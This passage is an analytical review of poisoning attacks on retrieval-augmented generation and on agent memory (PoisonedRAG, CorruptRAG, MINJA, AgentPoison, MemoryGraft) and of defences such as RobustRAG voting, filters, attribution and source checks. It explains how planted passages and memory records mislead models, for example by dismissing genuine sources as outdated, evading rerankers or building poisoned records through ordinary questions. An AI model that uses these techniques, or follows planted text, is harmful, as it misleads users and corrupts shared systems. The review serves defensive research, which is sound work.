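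The success rates do not depend on that measure, but they vary considerably between runs. With what look like identical settings, ToxicRAG succeeded on 88% of the Natural Questions in the main experiment and 71% in a later one. That 17-point gap is larger than its lead over the best rival attack, which was never more than 11 points. The study is good evidence that a single well-written passage can mislead a small model, but it does not establish which style of passage works best.

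### How the system's design changes the result

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) ran a more demanding test on the full Natural Questions knowledge base of about 2.7 million chunks. The test used 921 questions for which the top ten results included a correct document, with one planted passage per question. All four systems used the same model, GPT-5-mini, so differences between them come from how they find and process documents. GPT-5-mini is newer than any model in the original study.

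The simplest system retrieves ten chunks and answers in one step. An agent can search any number of times and reword its queries. A debate system gives each of the ten chunks to a separate copy of the model, and the copies debate before another call to the model writes the answer. A recursive system collects all the passages, typically about 2,600, from every article that seems relevant and writes code to inspect and compare them piece by piece.

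Korn compared two kinds of planted passage. One was a plain, encyclopedia-style false statement, much like an honest error or an outdated page. The other was a CorruptRAG passage, which begins with the question and dismisses other sources as outdated. The success rates below cover only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack and for which it retrieved the planted passage.

| System | Correct answers with no attack | Success, plain false passage | Success, CorruptRAG passage |
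|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The simple system is still the standard form of RAG, and one crafted passage among ten chunks misled it on four out of five questions. The attack still works on a newer model, GPT-5-mini, although that model is well behind the leading models of late 2026. Korn cites earlier work in which systems built on Claude were markedly more resistant, so the attack's success rate could be quite different for another model.

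The wording of the passage mattered more than its rank in the search results. Against the simple system, the CorruptRAG passage had a success rate 50 percentage points higher than the plain one across all 921 questions. Korn attributes 18 of those points to more reliable retrieval, since the search found almost every CorruptRAG passage but only about 62% of the plain ones, and the other 32 to the text being more persuasive once the model read it.

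Korn's success rates also appear to include answers that present both the true and the false version without choosing. If we count only wrong answers, the CorruptRAG passage produced 668 from the simple system, 270 from the agent, 269 from the recursive system and 14 from the debate system. On this count the agent does about as well as the recursive system, and it is much faster, taking a median of 11 seconds per question against 80. The debate system rarely gave a wrong answer, but it failed to give a definite answer to 41% of the questions even without an attack. This may be partly because Korn's version of the debate system departs from the published design.

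It isn't clear why the recursive system resisted so well. It may reason better about conflicting sources, or the planted passage may have had less influence among 2,600 others. Nobody adapted the passages to the individual systems. An attacker who knew the target was an agent might write a passage that remains convincing across several searches.

A good answer to a poisoned question gives the true version and warns the user that a document contradicts it. Korn estimates, after correcting for errors by the model that classified the replies, that the simple system did this for only 3% to 4% of the questions and the agent for 7% to 8%. In 63% of its wrong answers, the agent repeated the planted passage's language about outdated sources, which would have given users a false reason to believe the answer.

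### What a reranker stops

Most of these experiments left out the reranker, although many real systems use one. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) added one in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*. Their search fetched 100 candidates, and the reranker kept the top five. They trained the reranker on 1,000 ordinary questions from the same collection, with no examples of attacks. They planted five passages for each of 500 other questions.

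They also appended the user's question to every candidate before reranking, so a planted passage gains no advantage by beginning with the question. The table shows success rates on Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B. The last two rows are for a new attack that Yang and colleagues designed to get past the reranker.

| Attack | No reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% |
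| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a model | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| New attack, without access to the reranker | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| New attack, with access to the reranker | 82.2% | 72.2% |

The older attacks' success fell by at least half. A reranker, which processes the question and a passage together, can detect that the passage is incoherent even if its embedding is close to the question's. The improvement comes from the reranker and the appended question together, so an operator who installs only the reranker may see a smaller improvement.

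The new attack regains most of the lost effectiveness by making the false passage read like a focused, confident encyclopedia entry. If the attacker also has a copy of the reranker, a program changes about 1% of the characters, wherever this raises the reranker's score most. Yang and colleagues found that one such passage per question still succeeded on 58.6% of the questions in Natural Questions and 31.6% of those in MS-MARCO.

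Even without an attack, the system with the reranker answered only 37.4% of the Natural Questions correctly, partly because the researchers looked for the answer only in the first sentence of the reply. The comparison between rows is more reliable than any single rate. PoisonedRAG's 72.6% without a reranker is well below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported for PaLM 2, although both studies planted five passages and gave the model five chunks. The models, questions and scoring all differed, and each difference can change the result by many percentage points.

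### Questions the attacker cannot foresee

The basic result is now hardly disputed. The thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) calls poisoning with a few passages "well established" and treats its limits as the open question. One possible limit is that the attacker has to know what people will ask.

PoisonedRAG's attack usually still works when a question is reworded. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each question in five ways after the passages were in place. The black-box attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. An attacker therefore has to anticipate what users will ask, but not how they will phrase it. That is often easy, since anyone can guess that employees will ask how many days of leave they get.

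Some later attacks take less work per question, but the attacker still has to choose the questions. *Confundo* (2026) trains a language model to write the planted passages. On questions about news articles, its success rate was 83% for questions used in training and 74% for others. When the model was trained on questions about Harry Potter instead, the rate on those other news questions was 78%. The attacker still has to supply each new question before the model can write a passage for it. *UniC-RAG* (2025) sorts a large set of chosen questions into groups and writes one passage for each group, so the attacker plants fewer passages.

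In their survey, Xu and colleagues describe several other attacks, which aim at questions nobody has asked yet. GASLITE uses the embedding model to make a passage rank high for unseen questions about a chosen concept. MIRAGE invents user profiles, generates questions those users might ask and writes passages to suit them. Phantom plants a passage that the search retrieves when a chosen trigger appears in the question. Xu and colleagues class 31 of the 64 attack papers as having open-ended targets, but that count also includes attacks that extract unknown private documents.

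An attacker can get a text retrieved for many questions more easily than make it produce a false answer to each one. Zou and colleagues tested an older method that plants strings of meaningless characters, tuned to match a wide range of questions. On Natural Questions, these strings filled 99% of the places in the search results, but the attacker's answer appeared for only 1% of the questions. A false answer to one question doesn't work for an unrelated one, so an attacker who wants to affect many questions at once needs an effect that suits all of them, such as a slanted view of a topic, a planted command or a refusal.

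### Planting refusals

Xu and colleagues list two attacks, Blocker and MutedRAG, that make an assistant refuse to answer. A refusal can serve as the reply to any question, so the attacker doesn't have to invent a false fact for each one. The aim may be to keep the assistant from discussing a particular company, product or claim.

In the tests of harmless documents, models often declined to answer because the retrieved text did not cover the question. A planted passage could exploit this tendency, or the models' training to refuse dangerous requests, and the user would see an ordinary refusal. Anyone who checks the policy will notice a wrong answer about annual leave, but few people investigate a reply that no information is available.

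A passage written to produce a wrong answer can instead leave users with no answer. In Korn's debate system, the CorruptRAG passage raised the share of questions without a definite answer from 41% to about 72%. Debate between the copies of the model exposed the disagreement but could not resolve it.

### Short answers and write access

All four research groups used questions with short, checkable answers in their main experiments, because a program can then count the successes. Zou and colleagues also tested the black-box version on FEVER fact-checking claims, with 97% success, but those too have only a few possible verdicts. Korn found that questions with short answers, of about 15 characters, tended to be vulnerable in all four systems. Attacks failed more often on questions with longer answers in several parts, of about 56 characters. "How many days of leave do I get?" is an example of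 the more vulnerable kind. The results are much weaker evidence about requests to summarise a dispute or compare two contracts.

Automatic counting also overstates success somewhat. Zou and colleagues counted any reply containing the false answer as a success, which would include a reply that mentions it only to reject it. When they checked the replies by hand, the black-box success rate for GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. In Korn's simple system, about 92% of the replies to the CorruptRAG passage contained the false answer, but 83% counted as successes under the stricter definition.

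The largest assumption is that the attacker can write to the knowledge base. Zou and colleagues support it with an earlier estimate that someone could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, but they tested their attack on a private copy of Wikipedia, not the live site. Lu and colleagues also planted nothing in a public search engine or commercial product, and they treat who has write access as outside their study. The success rates therefore apply only once a passage is in the index. They do not measure how often attackers try to put one there or how often they succeed.

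Planting a passage is harder in practice than in the experiments, where the passages went into the index whole. An edit to Wikipedia has to survive until the operator next copies the page. Chunking may then separate the repeated question from the false statement, or put both in a chunk with some of the page's original text, which changes the embedding.

These obstacles are smaller when an application indexes whatever strangers send it, such as support tickets, which are often short enough to fit in a single chunk. An attacker can plant a false refund rule without an insider or a break-in by submitting a ticket that states the rule in the words other customers are likely to use.

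## Defending answers against planted passages: RobustRAG and source checks

In an ordinary RAG system, planted and genuine passages share one prompt, so a planted passage can undermine the others with a claim that they are out of date. RobustRAG, a defence introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), prevents this by having the model answer the question from each passage separately. The model replies "I don't know" if a passage contains nothing relevant, and a program then combines the answers. Korn's debate system also gave each chunk to its own copy of the model, but the copies then argued with each other. RobustRAG keeps the answers separate until the program combines them, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it.

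### A vote among ten passages

Combining the answers is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where the program can count votes. Suppose the search returns ten passages, and eight lead the model to the right answer, one to a rival answer, and one to "I don't know". Each time an attacker replaces a supporting passage with a planted one, the right answer loses a vote and the rival gains one.

| Supporting passages replaced | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the rival | Outcome |
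|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | Right |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | Right |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | Wrong |

The wording of the planted passages makes no difference, because a superb forgery gets one vote and so does a clumsy one.

The table shows the worst case, in which every displaced passage supported the right answer. An attacker who can only add passages displaces whichever genuine ones rank lowest. If four planted passages displaced the one supporting the rival answer, one that produced an abstention and two that supported the right answer, the right answer would still win by 6 votes to 4.

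Planted passages cannot change the result, whatever they contain, if the leading answer's margin among the remaining genuine passages is larger than the number of planted ones. With three supporters gone, the genuine vote is 5 to 1, and the margin of four is larger than the three planted passages. With four gone, the margin is three, which is too small against four planted passages.

RobustRAG's guarantee applies to individual questions. For a certified question, the answer stays at or above a stated quality whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. The guarantee assumes a limit on how many of the retrieved passages are planted, and it holds only where enough of the genuine ones support the right answer. Certifying a question also requires the clean passages and the correct answer, so researchers can do it on a test set, but an operator can't do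 it for a live question.

### Combining answers written in sentences

Counting votes fails when the model writes free-form answers, because "Mount Everest" and "The highest mountain is named Everest" would be counted as different answers. RobustRAG therefore extracts the distinct keywords from each separate answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and drops the rare ones. The model then answers the question again from the remaining keywords, listed alphabetically, without seeing any passage.

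This is less strict than a majority vote. Under the settings for short answers, if nine of the ten passages produce an answer, a keyword needs to appear in only two of those answers. In the example above, one passage already supports the rival answer, so a single planted passage would put its keyword on the list beside the right one, and the model would have to choose between them. To certify a question, the researchers work out which keywords an attacker could push past the threshold, run the model on every possible list, and take the worst result.

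Keywords lose too much information for longer texts such as biographies. For these, RobustRAG has a second method that works token by token. The model predicts the next token from each passage separately, and the program adds up the probabilities, so one passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the top token's lead is too small, the program can use the token the model would have written with no passages. Unlike the keyword method, which works with any model, this method needs access to the model's token probabilities.

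### Certified accuracy, ordinary accuracy and cost

The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on 100 questions of each kind, with ten Google Search passages per question. RealtimeQA contains questions about recent news. The short-answer rows use the keyword method. The last column shows the share of questions certified against one planted passage.

| Questions | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
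|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 21% | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 2% | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 10% | 57% | 56% | 31% |

RobustRAG reduces accuracy only slightly here when there is no attack. Another model graded biographies from 0 to 100, and the average score fell from 71.8 with ordinary RAG to 70.6 or 62.2, depending on the RobustRAG method.

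A certified accuracy of 31% leaves open whether an attacker can spoil the other 69% of answers. RobustRAG did much better than the certified minimum in tests with actual attacks. One PoisonedRAG passage among the ten produced the attacker's answer for 76% of the short RealtimeQA questions with ordinary RAG and 11% with RobustRAG. On Natural Questions, the rate fell from 38% to 9%. The scoring is lenient, however, because a reply counts as correct if it contains the right answer, even if it also gives the false one.

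RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long per question as ordinary RAG. Ten separate readings take less than ten times as long because each prompt is short. The accuracy figures depend on the language models tested, which are now obsolete, but the vote arithmetic applies to any model.

Isolation works less well for questions whose answer is spread over several documents. If the leave policy covers refunds for travel after a recall from holiday and the expenses policy sets the limit, an employee needs both passages to know how much to expect. RobustRAG can process passages in small groups instead. In one test, groups of three recovered all of a seven-point loss in accuracy, but the certified share fell because one planted passage can spoil a whole group.

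*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answer from each document only to decide which documents to keep. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The program then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and the language model reads that set together. If two sets are equally large, the program chooses the one with higher-ranked documents, on the reasoning that search engines have spent decades making top positions hard to manipulate.

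Their main theorem holds when an attacker corrupts up to a fifth of the documents, and the probability of a planted one getting through shrinks as the number of documents grows. The theorem also requires an accurate contradiction checker. With eight genuine documents, the checker must wrongly flag fewer than about 6% of pairs as contradictory, and this limit gets tighter as documents are added. The preference for high-ranked documents suits web search better than a plain vector database, where rank comes from similarity to the question, because a PoisonedRAG passage is written to resemble the question.

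### Filtering passages before the model reads them

A cheaper approach is to remove suspicious passages and let the model read the rest as usual. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, placed three filters between the search and the model:

1. A second embedding model converts the 50 retrieved passages into new vectors. The program sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest.
2. The program compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and discards near copies.
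3. A language model answers the question from memory, then discards passages that clearly contradict its answer, unless they show evidence of a legitimate update.

The default setup runs the first two and uses the third only when they disagree. It gave these results against PoisonedRAG's black-box attack, with GPT-3.5 writing the answers.

| Collection | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TRIS | Correct answers under attack, no defence | Correct answers under attack, TRIS |
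|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 33% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 13% | 58% |
| MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 32% | 76% |

The first two filters take about 12 milliseconds per question. The second filter alone reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%, so most of the protection comes from detecting the copied question at the start of each black-box passage. PoisonedRAG's white-box passages begin with optimised text instead, and the first two filters left their success rate at 53%. The first and third filters together reduced it to about 28%.

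Munir and colleagues describe three levels of attacker who know about the defence. They tested only the weakest, who knows which filters exist but not their settings. This attacker rewords the question at the start of each passage. The search still retrieved nearly all the reworded passages, and the second filter caught almost none of them. The attack succeeded on 32% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, compared with 45% with no defence. Running the third filter on every question lowered the success rate to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The stronger attackers, who also know the second embedding model or all the thresholds, remain untested.

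The third filter depends on what the model already knows, so it removed nothing on ten questions about events after the model's training. The same would happen with questions about a company's leave policy, which the model hasn't seen either. The filter's exception for updates is probably also a weakness, because CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG passages present the false answer as the updated one. The tests used only PoisonedRAG passages and variations on them. The clustering also needs a long list of results. With five retrieved passages instead of 50, the attack succeeded on 85% to 93% of the questions.

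Munir and colleagues also compared TRIS with a simplified version of RobustRAG. In a small test of 30 questions per collection, attacks on a well-tuned RobustRAG succeeded 6.7% of the time on Natural Questions and 3.3% on HotpotQA, so they don't claim that TRIS is safer. TRIS is faster, because RobustRAG made more than 30 model calls per question in that test.

### Why fluent falsehoods get through

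Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, found the same weakness in their own defence, which screens documents as they enter the store, ranks the retrieved ones by trust, and has three models from different companies vote on the answer. On the full Natural Questions knowledge base, the defence reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 79% to 1%.

Mohanty and colleagues then removed the question from the beginning of each planted passage and gave the passage an ordinary title. The false text stayed the same, and the attacker needed no access to the search system. All 500 passages they tested now got past the first screen. The attack succeeded on 62% of the questions with the full defence and 56% with no defence.

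The later layers made the problem worse because they treat agreement as a sign of truth. The trust ranking places passages higher when they resemble the other results, and passages written to support the same false claim closely resemble each other. On Natural Questions, planted passages began to outrank genuine ones once they made up about 21% of the results. When the three models disagreed, the system dropped the least trusted document, which was often genuine, and searched again.

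Voting couldn't correct this because all three models read the same passages. When planted text filled the context, the models' average agreement was 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, but nearly all their answers were wrong. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that using models from different companies doesn't make the votes independent, and that RobustRAG's separate readings are a better basis for voting.

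An alternative is a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable. This works against strings of meaningless characters but fails against PoisonedRAG, whose false passages come from a language model and read smoothly. Mohanty and colleagues cite a test from the original study in which the filter scored 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS-MARCO, where 0.5 is chance. A score of 0.25 means that a randomly chosen planted passage looks odder than a randomly chosen genuine one only a quarter of the time.

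Other surface checks have similar problems. Removing duplicates doesn't help, because the language model words each planted passage differently. Filtering out passages that match the question too closely risks removing the best genuine results. A planted passage can be well written and on topic but false, and none of these filters checks whether a passage is true.

Published success rates for such defences therefore mean little unless the defences have been tested against an attacker who knows how they work. Xu and colleagues found few defences that had been tested this way, and name RobustRAG as one of the exceptions. Assumptions about the attacker also vary. In *RAGSentinel* (2026), which describes a later certifiable defence, the strongest attacker knows the whole method but can't query the second model that the defence uses to inspect passages. RobustRAG's guarantee doesn't depend on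 this restriction.

### Tracing an answer to the passages behind it

When a false answer reaches a user, the operator needs to find and delete its source. RAGForensics, an earlier tool, uses a language model to check which retrieved passages are responsible for an answer that someone already suspects. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does the tracing before the model answers, so nobody has to notice a mistake first.

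The TRACE method relies on the fact that PoisonedRAG's passages all support the same false answer. For each retrieved passage, it calculates how strongly each token affects the probability that the model will write "Yes, the answer is:". It takes the five most influential tokens from each passage, excluding punctuation, common words and words from the question, and looks for words or phrases that recur across passages. It then repeats the calculation with each recurring word or phrase in place of "Yes, the answer is:". If influential tokens again recur across enough passages, it raises an alarm. In PoisonedRAG's example about who runs OpenAI, the recurring phrase would probably be "Tim Cook".

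On average across three small open models, TRACE with balanced settings detected 88% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of harmless questions. At its most sensitive setting, it detected over 90% of the attacks for nearly every model tested, and it identified at least part of the planted answer about 90% of the time on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO. With Llama 3.1 8B, it took about 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 9 seconds for RAGForensics. TRACE needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that rent a model through an online service usually don't have.

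False alarms are a serious problem when attacks are rare. If attackers targeted ten of every 10,000 questions, the balanced settings would catch about nine of them and raise about 1,300 false alarms. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using TRACE as a first screen and running further checks on whatever it flags.

TRACE also can't distinguish a planted consensus from a genuine one. On 17 harmless sets of results in which at least three passages supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%. RobustRAG depends on agreement among genuine passages, so TRACE can flag the same good evidence that RobustRAG accepts.

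Chen and colleagues tested TRACE against standard PoisonedRAG passages, which were written without knowledge of the defense, with five passages planted and five retrieved per question. They say their validation does not cover attacks with a single passage and may not cover attacks that word the false answer differently each time. An attacker who had read their paper would have reason to try both.

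### When most of the evidence is false

RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero when five of the ten passages are planted, because the genuine passages no longer outnumber them. In PoisonedRAG's original experiment, planted passages filled almost all the search results for Natural Questions, so reading each passage separately would have produced a nearly unanimous vote for the false answer. No method of counting votes can fix this, because the correct answer barely appears in what the model reads.

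Retrieving more passages helps if the store holds more genuine evidence. For a popular fact, a web search may return ten pages that all give the same answer, but a company's knowledge base may have just one chunk that says who pays the train fare. Ten passages retrieved from that knowledge base would then produce one vote for the right answer and nine for "I don't know". One planted passage would tie with the right answer, and two would outvote it.

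An accidental error can win the vote in the same way. If three departments keep copies of the old leave policy, which allows 20 days, and only personnel has the new one, which allows 25, the outdated answer wins by three votes to one.

### Checking documents before they enter the index

A source check establishes where a document came from and whether someone with authority approved it, regardless of how the passage reads or how many others agree with it. There is little research on this. Xu and colleagues' survey covers 42 attacks that act before retrieval but lists only four defences against them. D-RAG controls access to the store and records where content came from, and *Proof-Carrying Answers* attaches cryptographic proof of origin to the evidence behind an answer. The other two, RAGForensics and *Who Taught the Lie?*, trace a bad answer to its source after the fact, so even the count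 of four overstates the amount of work on keeping bad documents out.

As a simple check, the application can keep a list of approved documents with a hash of each, and index only files whose hash is on the list. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. An attacker can't get a false passage past this check by rewording it, because the file's hash still won't be on the list.

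*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* tested a layered defence that includes a list of approved documents, using 72 poisoned items and three attacks designed with the defence in mind. None of the 2,876 chunks that reached the model came from a planted document. This is a strong result against outsiders, whose documents the list excludes by design, but it doesn't show what would happen if an attacker got a document approved.

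Proof of origin doesn't protect against a dishonest or compromised source. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) cites a test in which an insider with valid signing credentials succeeded as often as with no defence. The setting comes from a study called RAGShield, where the insider changes a number in a real document, for example raising a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. Mohanty and colleagues report that such an edit leaves the document's embedding almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity above 0.999 to the original. RAGShield instead extracts the numbers and compares them with other sources and with the dates when official changes are due. For a leave policy, that would mean checking the 25 days against the employment contract or the payroll system.

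The timing of a check also matters. If it runs an hour after indexing, a false passage can appear in answers during that hour. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* counts an attack as successful if the search returns the planted item before the operator contains it.

An approved list of sources works for a staff handbook but not for a support assistant, which has to index what strangers write. Its operator can still label each ticket as a customer's statement, so the application doesn't treat a refund rule in a ticket as company policy. The label helps only if it stays with the text through chunking, search and reranking until the model answers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends keeping such records at each of these steps, and notes that current vector databases often hold little information about how trustworthy their contents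 are.

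## Writing to an agent's memory through ordinary questions: MINJA

A list of approved documents protects a store only if every entry starts as a document someone can approve. But many agents also write entries themselves, saving a record of what they did in each task and retrieving it when a similar task comes up. *SMSR* (2026), which proposes a defence for such memories, describes them as vector databases to which the agent typically adds one or more entries after every interaction.

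*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack on an agent's memory. The attacker has no access to the database but changes how the agent handles other people's requests just by asking it questions, as any user can.

### How one task becomes an example for the next

Suppose a doctor asks a hospital-records agent which drugs a patient received last month. The agent reasons about where to find the data, writes a database query, runs it and reports the result. It then saves the question with its reasoning and code. If a nurse asks something similar the next day, the agent embeds the new question, finds the few saved questions closest to it, and copies them into its prompt, with their reasoning and code, as worked examples. The model tends to imitate these examples, which usually helps because it doesn't have to work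 out the database's layout again.

The search compares the new question only with the saved questions, but the model also reads the saved reasoning. A record that pairs an ordinary question with false reasoning can therefore rank as high as one with correct reasoning. A PoisonedRAG attacker has to add the likely question to the passage, whereas a memory record already contains a question. Because the agent wrote the false reasoning, nothing in the record marks it as an outsider's text.

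### How MINJA plants a record

The attacker chooses a victim term, such as one patient's ID, and a target to put in its place, such as another patient's ID. The attacker wants the agent to look up the second patient whenever anyone asks about the first. A doctor might then read the wrong prescriptions.

The attacker asks normal questions about the first patient and adds a plausible reason for using the second patient's data. The agent accepts the reason, repeats it in its own reasoning, answers with the second patient's data and saves the record. The attacker then repeats the questions, shortening the reason each time. The search now returns the earlier poisoned records as examples, so the agent supplies the missing part itself. The memory ends up with records that pair an ordinary question with misdirected reasoning, and the agent follows them when a different user asks about the first patient.

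The attack works only if all users share one memory. Dong and colleagues say that many agent frameworks are built this way because a large pool of varied records improves performance. In a hospital, for example, a query solved for one staff member can help another. If each user had a separate memory, attackers would mislead only themselves, unless they took over someone else's account.

### The agents tested and the two success rates

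Dong and colleagues tested three agents. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital records, RAP shops on a simulated website with 1.18 million Amazon products, and a third, which they built themselves, answers multiple-choice exam questions. For each row of the table, they tried nine pairs of victim and target. The attacker asked 15 questions per pair, mixed at random with 50 honest questions from other users. For the exam agent, these numbers were 10 and 30.

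The first success rate is the share of the attacker's questions for which the agent produced the misdirected reasoning that could then be saved to its memory. The second is the share of later, ordinary questions about the victim term that the agent answered with the same misdirected reasoning.

| Agent and attack | Model | Record planted | Later user affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, swapped patient | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
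| EHRAgent, swapped medication | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, swapped product | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, swapped product | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam agent, wrong answer | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Exam agent, wrong answer | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

Planting a record was easier than affecting a later user, probably because the attacker's questions resemble each other more than they resemble the later user's. Performance on unrelated questions fell by less than 2 percentage points on average for the hospital and shopping agents, and by 10 points for the exam agent.

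### Memories that already hold honest records

The benign questions mixed in with the attack never mentioned the victim term, so the poisoned records had little direct competition. Even so, adding more benign questions sometimes weakened the attack. When Dong and colleagues raised their number from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on the patient swap, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on the medication swap, and it hardly changed on the product swap. They suggest that this is because questions about patients are short and similar, so a benign record about one patient can outrank a poisoned record about another.

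Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the patient swap with an empty memory and with legitimate records already stored. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama-3.1-8B. With six legitimate records, two of them about the victim, the rates fell to 7% and 0%.

The steep fall may partly reflect other conditions that made this test harder for the attacker. It covered a single pair of patients, and the attacker asked two questions instead of 15. The agent also matched questions by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so attaching an explanation to a saved question made it a worse match. When the attacker asked four questions and the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, success rose to 38% and 27%.

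Real agent memories hold far more than six records. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *MAFIA* that MINJA often fails when the memory holds thousands of legitimate records, but that a redesigned attack, also limited to asking questions, succeeded up to 90.7% of the time. A large memory is therefore not a reliable defense against later attacks of this kind.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) examined the same issue with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a different attack route. The attacker's only action is to plant one instruction in text that a tool returns to the agent, such as an email. The agent then works through a series of other tasks, each in a fresh session, so only its memory carries over. In the hardest version for the attacker, the memory began with about 50 benign chat sessions. The table shows the results for five open-source memory systems.

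| Memory system | Instruction stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Runs with at least one task affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.6% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 47.6% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 96.8% | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

Few individual tasks went wrong, but a run averaged about 22 tasks, so the attacker had many chances. The systems differ mostly in what happens after storage. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session, and this step often drops the instruction. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti stored the instruction in full, but its search returned short facts that left it out. Letta had been among the worst affected without the honest history, at around 15% of later tasks. Its core memory is always in the prompt, and the honest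 content already there may have kept the instruction out.

Unlike a collection of documents, an agent's memory can also gain new entries when the agent acts on a planted instruction, because the agent saves a record of what it did. A later search may return that record alongside the original. MemoryDojo found such records in all five systems. Several records of the same behaviour can look like an established practice to the model.

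### Direct access, forged experience and website buttons

The earlier attack *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes a much stronger attacker, who can write records directly into the store and has a copy of the embedding model. The attacker uses the model to find a trigger, a short phrase that moves any question containing it into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space, where the planted records are the nearest neighbours. The agent handles questions without the trigger normally.

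Planted records made up less than 0.1% of the store. The average success rate was above 80% according to the paper's abstract, but the figures in its introduction are 82% for retrieving the planted records and 63% for the whole attack. The trigger also has to appear in the user's request, which MINJA doesn't require.

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) falls between the two. Srivastava and He hid forged records of past successes in a document such as a software project's README file. The records recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks, and label them as validated. The agent reads the document, runs the code in it and so builds the poisoned memory itself. In 12 test queries, 23 of the 48 retrieved records were forged, although only 10 of the 110 records in the store were. The attacker's document had also supplied the other 100, so the forgeries were not tested against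 records of real work. Srivastava and He measured only what the search returned, not how often the agent then took a shortcut.

The best evidence of memory planting outside the laboratory comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported on web pages with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt requests a summary and also instructs the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields that included health and finance. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Tools for adding such buttons are freely available.

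These are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the preference, or whether anyone received different advice as a result. Its example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. Microsoft also says results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Still, the method doesn't need a shared memory, because the victim's own click delivers the instruction.

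### Separate memories and records of origin

Giving each user a separate memory blocks MINJA in its basic form and helps with privacy, but it gives up the shared experience that made a common memory attractive. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which separate stores, a filter on each record's owner, or an ownership check after the search could each stop one user's entries from reaching another. None of these would stop an attack through a poisoned email or a website button, because it writes to the user's own memory.

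Another defence is to record where each entry came from and limit what the agent may do with it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tested a system that fixes each entry's authority when the agent saves it, based on where the entry came from. The agent then refuses, for example, to send data to an address it learned from an untrusted source. Across eight models, the system blocked all 1,152 attempts using four published attacks, including MemoryGraft. Without the system, the same attacks succeeded 38.2% of the time. The agents completed as many ordinary tasks as before.

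MINJA was not among the four, and it would be a harder test. Srivastava and He propose that an agent sign each record of a task it has completed and ignore unsigned ones, which would exclude MemoryGraft's forgeries. But under MINJA the agent itself writes the poisoned record, so the signature could be valid. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature proves who wrote an entry but not that the entry is true. Labeling an entry only as "from a user" is no better, since MINJA's questions and Microsoft's pre-filled prompts both arrive as user messages. In a shared memory, the label would have to identify which user.

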